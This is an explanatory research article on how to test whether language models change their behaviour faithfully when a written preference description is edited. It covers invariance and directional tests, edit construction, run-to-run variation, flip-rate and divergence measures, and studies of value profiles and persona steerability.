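# Do language models respond faithfully when a written description of someone's preferences is edited?

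## What it means to respond faithfully to an edited description

A preference description is any natural-language text that tells a language model what a person or organisation wants, values or permits. It may be a paragraph about someone's taste in films, a company's rules on refunds, or a line in a system prompt, which is the set of instructions a deployer places before the conversation. The person or organisation the system acts for is its principal. Developers like preference descriptions because they are easy to write and almost anyone can correct them. A customer who has stopped eating meat can change one sentence, whereas an older shopping system might need weeks of new purchases to update its suggestions.

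Being able to edit a description is useful only if the model's behaviour changes to match. Researchers test this with a counterfactual edit. They change the description, keep the rest of the input fixed, and compare the model's outputs.

### How a description affects the output

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The description of someone's preferences is usually part of the same sequence as the task.

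Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple version of this in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*. They used LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had trained only to predict the next token. Their prompt contained three short descriptions of film tastes, each followed by three suitable films with a remark on each, and then a new description for the model to continue from. The model's suggestions for "space exploration movies that are funny" included *Spaceballs* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Its suggestions for films where the murderer is involved from the beginning included *Se7en*, with the remark that the film reveals its killer from the beginning. The film actually reveals him much later, so the remark matched the wording of the description without the film matching its meaning.

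Given a task *x* and a description *d*, the model assigns each possible output *y* a probability P(*y* | *x*, *d*). Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, show how changing *d* can change these probabilities. Their model predicts how a person with a given "value profile" would answer a question. Asked whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, it gave "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile put the collective good above individual needs, and "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty.

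Sorensen and colleagues had trained their model on profiles paired with real ratings, so it had a good opportunity to learn how the two are connected. But the expression P(*y* | *x*, *d*) doesn't guarantee such a connection. Training determines how *y* depends on *d*, and that dependence can come from any association between words. For example, the word "quiet" might raise the probability of a countryside spa because the two often occur together in travel writing, regardless of what the client meant.

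Responses also vary by chance, because the software usually draws each token at random from the distribution. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes one persona prompt that produced three different sets of attributes in three separate conversations. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of an edit's effect.

### Imitating, predicting, serving and acting

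"Persona" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research into role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, and personalization, where the model serves a user whom the persona describes. A finer division helps in judging how models respond to edits.

In a hypothetical case, a travel company uses a model as its booking agent, and one client's profile contains the sentence "prefers quiet hotels". A model that imitates the client writes in her voice and might complain about noise from the lift. A model that predicts her judgments estimates how many stars she would give a room above a bar. A model that serves her recommends hotels and leaves the choice to her, while one that acts for her spends her money on a room.

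Skill at one of these jobs is weak evidence of skill at another. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes eloquent Victorian prose, and so would pass a text-based test of role-play, but puts meat in a vegetarian's grocery basket.

The standard for success also differs, because a model's predictions of someone's judgments can be checked against the person's real answers, while faithfulness is judged against the description. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) distinguishes acting as a profile prescribes from resembling the actual person, and argues that no fixed profile can capture someone who is careful with colleagues and joking at dinner. Radlinski and colleagues raise a related worry, that people's stated preferences may not match their later choices. The client may ask for quiet and then enjoy the room above the bar. The description would then be at fault, but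 an agent that booked her a quiet room would still have responded to it faithfully.

Researchers do not always say which of these they are measuring. *Back in Style* (2026) argues that the common ways of giving a simulated user a persona never specify what a measure of fidelity should quantify.

### Four requirements

Suppose the booking agent receives the same request for three nights in Lisbon 100 times, each time with the same list of hotels. When the profile has no sentence about noise, the agent books a quiet hotel in 40 of the runs. All the numbers in this example are made up.

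A directional test predicts which way a model's behaviour will move when the description is edited. Adding "prefers quiet hotels" should increase the number of quiet hotels the model chooses, while adding "prefers lively hotels" instead should reduce it. A good test also includes sentences such as "is tired of quiet hotels", which contains the word "quiet" but should reduce the number.

**Size.** Preferring something is weaker than insisting on it. A rise from 40 to 70 looks sensible. A rise to 41 would barely reflect the client's preference, and a rise to 100 would treat it as a requirement, even though some of the rooms would be an hour outside the city at twice the price. Both changes are in the requested direction but miscalibrated. The sentence does not determine a correct number, and two experienced human travel agents would probably choose different ones. The order is easier to check,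 because the count should rise from "slightly prefers" to "prefers" to "will only accept".

A faithful response has no side effects. The edit concerns noise, so the agent should not change the client's seat on the plane, her budget or the tone of her confirmation email. Judging this takes some care because an edit can have indirect consequences. If the quiet hotels in Lisbon are far from the conference, extra taxi fares follow from the edit and don't count as a side effect. Switching to large-print vouchers, on the assumption that people who like quiet are old, would be a side effect. Some edits, such as a new favourite colour, should change nothing at all and are called placebo edits.

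An edit that keeps the meaning of a description should not change the model's behaviour, and a test that predicts no change is called an invariance test. "Would rather stay somewhere without noise" is a paraphrase, so the count of runs ending in a quiet hotel should stay near 70 out of 100. Some variation is expected by chance. If each run independently has a 70% chance of ending in a quiet hotel, the count has a standard deviation of about 4.6, and the difference between two such counts has one of about 6.5. A gap of ten between two phrasings would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats them differently. Exact paraphrases are also rarer than they seem, since "can't stand noise" is already a stronger statement. Radlinski and colleagues called for this kind of stability in 2022, arguing that profiles are of limited use to the people editing them if small changes in wording shift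 the recommendations.

The requirements have to be applied together, because an agent can meet some of them without responding faithfully. An agent that ignored the profile would pass every test in which nothing should change, and one that merely matched the word "quiet" against hotel reviews would get the direction right on the easiest edit. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) defines the steerability of a recommender as its ability to update recommendations "appropriately" after a user edits a profile, and most of the difficulty is in determining what counts as appropriate.

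Researchers who edit facts stored in a model's parameters use similar criteria. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores such an edit by whether the model gives the new fact, whether it still does so when the question is paraphrased, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. The criteria don't include size, presumably because a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't vary by degree.

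### Where these ideas come from

Editable profiles are older than the language models that now use them. Most recommenders of the 2010s represented a user by ratings or a list of numbers, and a user whose tastes changed had to re-rate many items to shift the results. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, built a film recommender that could describe a user's tastes in sentences. It averaged the user's ratings over all the films with a given tag, did the same for pairs of tags, and used templates to turn the strongest results into statements, such as that the user doesn't like films tagged "adventure" unless they are also tagged "thriller". Users could shorten or reject a statement, and the system then deleted the corresponding weight, but they could not write their own statements.

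In a study of 122 people, participants fully accepted 57% of the single-tag sentences and 34% of the two-tag ones, not counting the example film attached to each. But their corrections hardly changed the quality of the recommendations. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the version that also used general popularity rose from 0.643 to 0.645, and the version without popularity fell from 0.499 to 0.484. Neither difference was statistically significant.

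In this early system, unlike its successors, each sentence was generated from a number in the scoring formula, so deleting the sentence changed the score by simple arithmetic. In 2022, Radlinski and colleagues proposed letting people edit the text however they liked and basing recommendations on the text alone. This gave users much richer control, but the effect of an edit could no longer be calculated that way and had to be tested, which they suggested doing with simulated edits.

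*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted these tests from software engineering, where engineers often cannot say what a program's correct output is but can say how two outputs should relate. The paper introduced a method for testing language systems called CheckList and named the invariance test and the directional test. Swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline should not change its estimated sentiment (an invariance test), and adding "You are lame." should not make the sentiment more positive (a directional test). In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the location swaps and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. Neither kind of test requires labeled correct answers, which is much of their appeal for preference descriptions, where correct answers are scarce.

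Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked the same question about instructions. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task properly, some described a different task (is this sports news?), some inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, and some added no words. Models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters worked from a small number of examples in each format.

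The models learned as fast with the irrelevant remark as with the proper instruction. Some models learned more slowly with mildly misleading instructions but not absurd ones, while others did the reverse. T0++, a model tuned to follow instructions, saw no examples and scored 78% on inference when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same score it got with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%. The models generally did much worse with templates that had no added words, so they were not simply ignoring the extra text, but its meaning often made little difference.

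*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) has since weakened part of this argument by testing people on the same kinds of prompt. Given an irrelevant remark, people also fell back on the inference task and did well at it, so models can hardly be faulted for doing the same. People and models still differed on misleading instructions, which were tested with sentence pairs where the inference task and the instructed task had opposite answers. People did what the instruction asked. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep doing inference, while GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though with high variance.

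The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often current models fail. The design of the misleading condition is still useful, because a model that followed the text would give a different answer from one that ignored it.

### Why accuracy on unedited descriptions is not enough

Ordinary accuracy tests usually lack that feature. If the booking agent is scored on 1,000 real clients, 800 of whom like quiet hotels, it can be right 80% of the time by booking a quiet hotel for everybody, without using any of the profiles.

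The same problem occurs in real data sets. *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022) reports that a model trained on only the second sentence of each inference pair reached 69.8% accuracy, against 89.2% for a model trained on both, although the question makes no sense without the first sentence. In the 2019 film study, a list of the most popular films, identical for everyone, beat every personalised method on one of the four measures, which scores how high the list ranks the first film that the user likes.

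The problem is worse when profiles are skewed toward likes. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a recommender that wrote its profiles from users' reviews. The average rating in both of its data sets was 4.0 out of 5, so the vast majority of profiles contained only likes. A good score on such data is almost no evidence of how the recommender would respond if a user added a dislike to their profile.

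Accuracy on test data can mislead even when the examples are chosen because they contain the feature in question. Ribeiro and colleagues found that two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on film-review sentences that contain a negation. The same models failed 74.0% and 30.2% of simple constructed cases such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Natural sentences contain other clues to the answer, most of which are missing from the constructed ones.

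Sorensen and colleagues trained a matching baseline model that knew nothing about the rater and measured how much each kind of description improved on it. Demographic facts added little on most of their data sets, except for a survey of political opinion, where party leanings matter. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and compared the spread in behaviour with the spread across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation in every model and data set, so they had an effect beyond that of rewording. Neither comparison shows that the meaning of the text caused the effect.

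Sorensen and colleagues tested whether their model's predictions change in the direction the description implies. They picked pairs of value profiles that led to very different predictions for the same question, then had a second model, Gemini, match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was right in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the data set, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that their model gets the direction right when two descriptions differ sharply. But changing only "prefers" to "slightly prefers" in a profile is a far smaller change than the difference between the profiles in any of those pairs.

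## How edits are built and the response is scored

In an experiment with edited descriptions, the researcher chooses a base description, writes edited versions of it, checks them, decides how the model's behaviour should change, runs the model repeatedly on every version and compares the results. A mistake at any step can make a faithful model look unfaithful, or the reverse.

### Choosing a base and writing the edits

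The base case has to leave room for behaviour to change. If the booking agent already picks a quiet hotel in 98 of 100 runs, adding "prefers quiet hotels" can raise the count by two at most, so an agent that ignored the sentence would look much like one that followed it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) starts from a shopping case in which every condition favours a purchase, then mostly worsens one condition at a time, which leaves the agent plenty of room to hold back.

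*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) selected its cases for their sensitivity to the edits. This finds effects efficiently, but a random sample would probably show fewer of them.

The table lists the main kinds of edit, using a profile that contains the sentence "prefers quiet hotels" and mentions the client's favourite colour.

| Edit | Example | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
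| Reversal | "prefers lively hotels" | Fewer quiet hotels |
| Change of degree | "will only accept quiet hotels" | More quiet hotels (fewer for "slightly prefers") |
| Deletion | The profile no longer mentions noise | Fewer quiet hotels, at the agent's usual rate for such a client |
| Addition of an irrelevant detail | "prefers quiet hotels and owns a red suitcase" | No change |
| Paraphrase | "likes hotels to be quiet" | No change |
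| Placebo edit | Favourite colour changes from green to blue | No change |
| Removal of telltale keywords | "sleeps badly if there is noise at night" | Little or no change |

Deleting a preference is easy to confuse with reversing it. A client who deletes the sentence asking for a quiet room hasn't asked for a noisy one, so an agent that starts booking noisy rooms has overreacted.

Removing keywords is a harder version of the paraphrase test, because an agent can't pass by matching the word "quiet". The new sentence rarely means exactly the same as the original, so the table allows a small change in the response.

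Even a close paraphrase can have different connotations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked into why a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. "Hooked" hints at addiction, so it is debatable whether the model overreacted to a word or responded to a real difference in meaning.

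### Atomic concept edits

Researchers who write edits by hand mostly test concepts they already expect to affect the response. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for concepts to test. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt. A single edit can change several words. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt about a man and his son also changes "his" to "her".

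Their system uses a language model to list the concepts in a prompt, including unstated ones such as the time of day, and to propose edits that might achieve a given goal. The target model responds to the edited prompt, and an automatic rater checks whether the response meets the goal. The system uses many such results to write a plain-English list of the kinds of edit that work and the kinds that don't, which the paper calls a constitution.

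The three goals were to make a model answer in fewer than 50 words, make it get algebra problems wrong, and make an image generator produce pictures that don't match their captions. Adding irrelevant variables to the algebra problems could make GPT-5 fail, but tended not to affect Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini. Among the image generators, GPT-Image did worse when an edit removed a relation or the object of a verb, while Imagen 4 did worse when an edit added details that clashed with the setting.

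Guiding new edits with the constitution raised the success rate in all 14 combinations of model and task. For GPT-5 on the word limit task, it rose from 33% to 86%. The average relative increase was 186%, but individual increases ranged from 9% to 768%.

These success rates are weak evidence of faithfulness, because an attempt could use up to four edits in a row and succeeded if the behaviour reached the goal, whether or not the change in meaning justified the change in behaviour. Kalibhat and colleagues also assume that the rater is reliable, and none of their tasks involves a preference description. The useful part for preference research is that each edit changes only one concept, which leaves fewer possible explanations for a change in behaviour.

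### Checking the edits

The simplest check is to count the changed words. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which studies how models alter the certainty of scientific claims, uses word edit distance, the smallest number of words one must add, remove or replace to turn one sentence into another. A low distance shows that an edit is small, but a small edit can change the meaning completely. In an example from *Invariant Atoms* (2026), changing one word turns a request to describe the hunting behaviour of cats into a request about their sleeping behaviour.

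Researchers often have a language model write the edits, and models tend to change more than instructed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and model revisions of the same essays, using numerical representations of their meaning. The model's revisions changed the meaning more than the human ones did, and mostly in a common direction, even when the model was told to make minimal edits.

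*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how such extra changes can create a false effect. The study examined reward models, which score responses and help to train language models. GPT-4o rewrote film reviews to change whether they began with a vowel, which should barely affect the score. But the researchers had put typos into the reviews that began with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected them without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that two-point rise to the first letter.

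Their remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite the text again, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. In this example, both rewrites were free of typos and scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same sort of unrequested changes in both directions, so it would fail if the rewriter made every "quiet" profile sound elderly and every "lively" one sound young.

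A second model can screen the edits, but it makes errors too. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests systems that match patients to clinical trials. It edits a patient's record so that a system's stated reasons for rejecting the patient no longer hold, then checks whether the decision changes. The strongest baseline changed its decision on 65% of the edits that a model had approved, but a clinician who audited a sample found only about 80% of the edits valid. A perfectly consistent system might therefore have scored only about 80%, so the baseline's shortfall may be smaller than the 65% suggests.

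Valid edits still need a comparison group, because a large effect doesn't by itself show that the model responded to the change in meaning. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), edits that changed the meaning altered a model's internal representations more than superficial edits did, but rewrites that kept the meaning also had large effects, sometimes larger ones.

One partial solution is to compare edits of similar size. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) sorted edits into ten groups by how much of the text they changed, then drew equal numbers of each type from every group. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agents' answers 19.7 percentage points more often than changes in order, layout or irrelevant context did. *AgentDiff* calls paraphrases and synonyms "meaning-bearing", but every edit was supposed to keep the meaning, so the result compares two kinds of wording effect.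 A small model with 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases and one with 7 billion checked them, so part of the gap may come from paraphrases that accidentally changed the question.

### Deciding what should happen

Researchers should decide on the expected response before they see any results, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards for whatever the model did. They can determine the expected response in several ways.

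Human judgment is the most widely applicable standard, but people disagree. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people, each playing the shopper in a given profile, how far an agent should go without checking with them. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement probably reflects stable differences between people, because a person's answers were partly predictable from their other answers. If so, there is no single correct response, and a majority vote would hide that.

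When the description is a precise rule, a program can recompute the correct answers after an edit. For example, if a shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, the correct decision changes only for returns made between day 15 and day 30. Labels produced this way are exact and take little work to produce, and they identify the cases that should stay the same as well as the ones that should change. But if the rule can't be turned into code, as when a policy allows refunds within a "reasonable" time, the researcher needs human judges again.

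Recommender researchers can score the response using the tags that items already have. After a user adds "no more adventure films" to their profile, fewer of the recommended films should have the tag "adventure". Tags are often incomplete, so a film without the tag may still be an adventure film. Scoring by tags also favours shallow systems, because a system that only matches words in the profile against tags can get a perfect score.

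A language model can judge open-ended responses that have no tag or formula to score them by, as Gemini did for the value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues. But the judge may have the same associations as the model under test. If both treat a liking for quiet as a sign of old age, the judge may not mark the large-print vouchers as an error. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with human ones gives an estimate of its error rate, though human disagreement is then a problem again.

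### Run-to-run variation

Outputs vary by chance, so the model has to respond to each version many times. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses per version. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function returns. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", 1 of 30 responses made the error. The new names don't change what the function does, so the model clearly failed an invariance test.

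Thirty runs are enough to detect a large effect, but not a modest one. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 runs has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Roughly a quarter of edits with no effect would still appear to shift the rate by more than 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this by counting an edit as effective only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moves by 15 or less.

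They also filter out unstable behaviours, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. This suits their aim of testing whether explanations can predict behaviour, but a study of faithfulness should keep such cases because instability under rewording is part of what it measures.

Researchers can remove most of the chance variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to zero. The software then picks the most probable token each time. This can also hide real effects. If an edit raises the probability of booking the quieter of two hotels from 10% to 45%, the agent will still book the noisier one.

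More runs on one profile reduce the uncertainty about that profile only. Even 10,000 runs on a single client provide very little evidence about other clients, so a general claim needs many profiles, with each profile (not each run) treated as one observation.

### Comparing the effect of meaning with the effect of wording

In a made-up example, a different client's profile says she travels for work and needs fast internet. The agent picks the quiet hotel in 30 of 100 runs. With five paraphrases of the profile, it picks that hotel 26, 29, 31, 34 and 38 times. With "prefers quiet hotels" added, it does so 70 times.

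The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At both 30% and 70% it is 4.6 points, as in the Lisbon example, and the standard error of the difference between two versions is 6.5 points. The edit raised the rate by 40 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27 to 53, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The highest rate among the five paraphrases is 38%, eight points above the base, but this difference is only 1.2 standard errors. Picking the most extreme of five results also exaggerates the effect, so it is better to consider the base and all five paraphrases together. Their rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and chance alone would produce about 4.6. These results show no sign that wording matters, although real differences of two or three points could easily go undetected.

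With 1,000 runs per version and the same percentages, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the spread would be a real effect of wording. That effect would still be small compared with the effect of meaning, since the largest shift from a paraphrase (eight points) is a fifth of the shift from the edit.

An edit that raised the rate to 42% would be much less convincing. With 100 runs, that is 1.8 standard errors above the base and only four percentage points above the highest rate among the paraphrases.

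The researcher also needs to paraphrase the edited version to complete the comparison. If "prefers quiet hotels" gives 70% but "would rather not hear the street" gives 45%, much of the 40-point effect may depend on the word "quiet". Averaging over several wordings of both versions gives a fairer estimate of the effect of meaning.

### Flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes after an edit. For *N* cases, it is

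flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*a*′ᵢ ≠ *a*ᵢ],

where *a*ᵢ is the decision in case *i* before the edit, *a*′ᵢ is the decision after it, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. Zhang and Guo use this formula under the name "inconsistency rate".

When decisions vary by chance, the flip rate alone can make an edit's effect look much larger than it is. If the agent picks the quiet hotel 30% of the time, two independent runs of the same profile will disagree with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the edit raises that rate to 70%, a run of the old profile and a run of the new one will disagree with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%.

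Researchers can deal with this by reporting the flip rate for reruns of the unedited text alongside the flip rate for edited text, or by comparing the most common decision over many runs. Separating the flips by direction also helps. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* reports a "predicted flip rate", the share of edited cases that move in the direction specified in advance. In the hotel example, 49% of pairs move towards quiet and 9% move away, and the 40-point difference is the true effect.

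When there are many possible outcomes, such as 20 hotels or a rating from one to five stars, a single percentage loses information. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions, *P* and *Q*, by measuring how far each is from their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*).

The sums run over all the outcomes. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. A change from 30% to 70% quiet hotels gives 0.119, while a change from 30% to 38% gives 0.005. The first divergence is 23 times the second, although the change in percentage points is only five times as large, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift. Its square root, which is a distance in the strict mathematical sense, is 0.34 for the first change and 0.07 for the second.

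A simpler alternative is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It gives 0.40 and 0.08. Both measures ignore direction, so an agent that moved from 70% to 30% would get the same score as one that moved from 30% to 70%. Both also tend to be above zero even when nothing has changed. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out this bias for total variation distance. By that measure, two sets of 100 runs of the base profile would be about 0.05 apart on average.

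### What else an edit implies

A description leaves most facts about a person unstated, and a model infers likely ones from the text. Editing one sentence can therefore change what the model infers about everything else, so even a large and well-measured effect can come from something other than the edited preference.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used simulated shoppers to show that changing one detail in a prompt can change the other details a model fills in. They varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the regular price and asked GPT-4o mini for other facts about the situation. At higher prices, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a rival product, and a later expiry date. An experimenter who changes one price doesn't change any of these facts, although they may well vary together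 in real shops.

The simulated purchases were also unrealistic. As the price rose, demand among the simulated shoppers first rose and then fell, even excluding the case where the product was free, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 people fell steadily.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that somebody set the price to $5 and changed nothing else. It could also mean that the price happens to be $5, in which case the price is evidence about the shop, the product and the competition. In the notation of causal inference, the first reading is P(*Y* | do(*D*)) and the second is P(*Y* | *D*), where *Y* is the purchase and *D* is the price. Models learn mostly from text about prices that nobody set at random, and the second reading fits that text better.

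An obvious solution is to state more of the facts, but this can make the simulated responses less realistic. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to price differences. In another test, the average error in predicted purchase rates was 0.225 when the prompt gave 14 demographic facts. It fell to 0.097 when they added a score for how readily the person spends money, then rose to 0.193 as they added more facts, up to 30. Gui and Toubia suggest that mentioning a fact makes the model give it too much weight. However, they added the facts in one fixed order, so which facts they added may matter more than how many.

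Their preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and what range it comes from. This reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397 and helped every other model they tried. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from being the customer to being an expert predicting a customer, which may explain some of the improvement.

Lin and colleagues found the same problem in a wider range of models and proposed a way to detect it. They exposed simulated people to one of two conditions, such as an agent that praises a book or one that criticises it, then asked about facts the conditions could not have changed, including race and citizenship. The answers often differed between conditions, which means the experiment was comparing different people. Adding general demographic details to the personas made this worse at first for several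 models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually helped. They also checked political ideology, which a real person might report differently after reading a leading statement, so some of the differences may not be errors.

The comparison can work even if simulated people are inaccurate in some respects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a condition due to Perkowski, that the model's errors are the same on average in both versions. Subtracting one result from the other then cancels the errors. But realistic answers are poor evidence that this condition holds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found only a weak relation between how realistic simulated answers were and how accurately they reproduced an intervention's effects.

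The same thing can happen with a preference description. When the client adds "prefers quiet hotels", the agent may infer that she is older and richer, and book somewhere more expensive. The edit didn't change her age or budget, though the inference might be a reasonable guess about people who write such a sentence. Researchers can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation for each version, how old the client is and how much she can spend. If the estimated budget is much higher after the edit, some of the change in bookings may be due to the model assuming she is richer.

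Stating her budget in both versions would hold it fixed, but might lead the agent to give price more weight than it otherwise would. Researchers could also tell the agent that only the sentence about noise has changed. That removes the ambiguity, but a deployed agent often sees only the latest version of a profile, so it might respond quite differently from the tested agent.

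## Whether behaviour moves in the direction the description implies

Changing behaviour in the right direction is the least demanding part of a faithful response. Models do this easily when two descriptions differ a lot or when the text states outright what should come first. Results for single-sentence edits are more mixed.

### Turning ratings into a value profile

Sorensen and colleagues built their system in two parts. An encoder takes some of a person's past ratings, such as judgments of whether a comment is toxic, and generates a value profile, a short description of values that might explain those ratings. A decoder takes the profile and a new question, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The decoder never receives the past ratings, so its only information about the person is the profile.

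The main encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers prompted without further training. They fine-tuned the decoder, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, on the ratings of half the people and tested it on the other half. They chose not to train the encoder partly to keep the profiles readable. Training the two models together might have produced a private code in which "values tradition" meant, say, that the person dislikes swearing.

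To measure how useful a profile is, the researchers fine-tuned a second decoder on the same ratings with no information about the person. They scored both by their loss on new ratings, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the decoder gave to the answer the person actually chose. The information in the profile is the drop in loss:

information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile.

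Suppose the decoder gives a person's actual answer a probability of 40% without the profile and 60% with it. The loss on that answer falls from 0.92 to 0.51 (using natural logarithms), so the profile's score on that answer is 0.41. A profile that makes the predictions worse has a negative score.

The decoder predicted best when it was shown a person's past ratings directly. On the four larger data sets, Gemini's profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings, which is a lot for a short text that anyone can read and edit.

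However, this measure can't show whether the decoder understands the profile or relies on associations. The useful information can also be coarse. When the researchers assigned each person in the political opinion and toxicity data to one of just eight profiles, predictions were about as good as with individual profiles. Two profiles kept 51% of the information in the political opinion data and 60% in the toxicity data. In the toxicity data, one of the two described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to harm. A decoder could do well on such data by sorting people into a few broad types, without taking each sentence into account.

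### The common-sense test

For each question, the researchers ran the decoder with 100 profiles and picked the two whose predictions differed most, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. They then had Gemini match these profiles to their predictions.

In the vaccination example, the judge had to match the profile about individual liberty with the prediction that refusing a vaccine is probably moral. This would be easy if the decoder followed the ordinary meaning of the profiles. If the decoder relied on arbitrary associations, the judge would be right only half the time.

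| Subject of the ratings | Number of ratings | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| US political opinions | 731,000 | 94.8% |
| Hate speech | 37,000 | 96.3% |
| Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 65,000 | 95.5% |
| Moral judgments | 199,000 | 91.7% |
| UK political opinions | 3,100 | 89.8% |
| Preferred chatbot replies | 8,000 | 80.0% |

The judge was least accurate on the two smallest data sets, possibly because the decoder had the least data to learn from. The type of task may also matter, since choosing between two chatbot replies is different from the other tasks.

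The 100 profiles form 4,950 possible pairs, and the test used only the pair with the largest difference for each question. This selection doesn't entirely favour the decoder, since a large, senseless reaction to an odd phrase would also be likely to get picked. The high accuracy shows that such reactions are rare among the largest differences, but it provides very little evidence about the thousands of pairs with smaller differences.

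The researchers also swapped whole profiles. Because a swap changes all of a profile's statements about a person at once, the result can't show which statement moved the prediction, or whether the decoder would respond to a change in only one. They list profiles with conflicting values as a question for future work.

The vaccination example comes from the moral judgment data, in which each "rater" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person. The two sides therefore mix values less than people usually do. A person who cares about both liberty and the collective good would be a harder case.

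A Gemini model also wrote the profiles, so the judge may share the writer's assumptions. Training the decoder on human ratings limits this problem, but only human judges could rule it out.

Finally, the decoder had been trained for this exact task, whereas most deployed systems use a general-purpose model with a description in its prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, give some idea of how much training matters. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how the odds of two answers shifted. They tested 57 attributes in seven small open models, each before and after its general training to follow instructions. Training changed the strength of the effects unevenly. In one model it amplified most of them but shrank the effect of gender. The effects generally kept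 their direction, which seems to be mostly set before the models are trained as assistants. Because the study compares two versions of each model with each other, it doesn't show that the shared direction is the one the description implies.

### Steerability in 2024

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) introduced an early benchmark for general-purpose models in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" into the system prompt as principles to abide by. They then asked the model whether it would say other things, such as that it takes a haphazard approach to tasks. Each of the 32 traits had statements for it (the positive direction) and against it (the negative direction), and the researchers varied the number of statements in the prompt, *k*.

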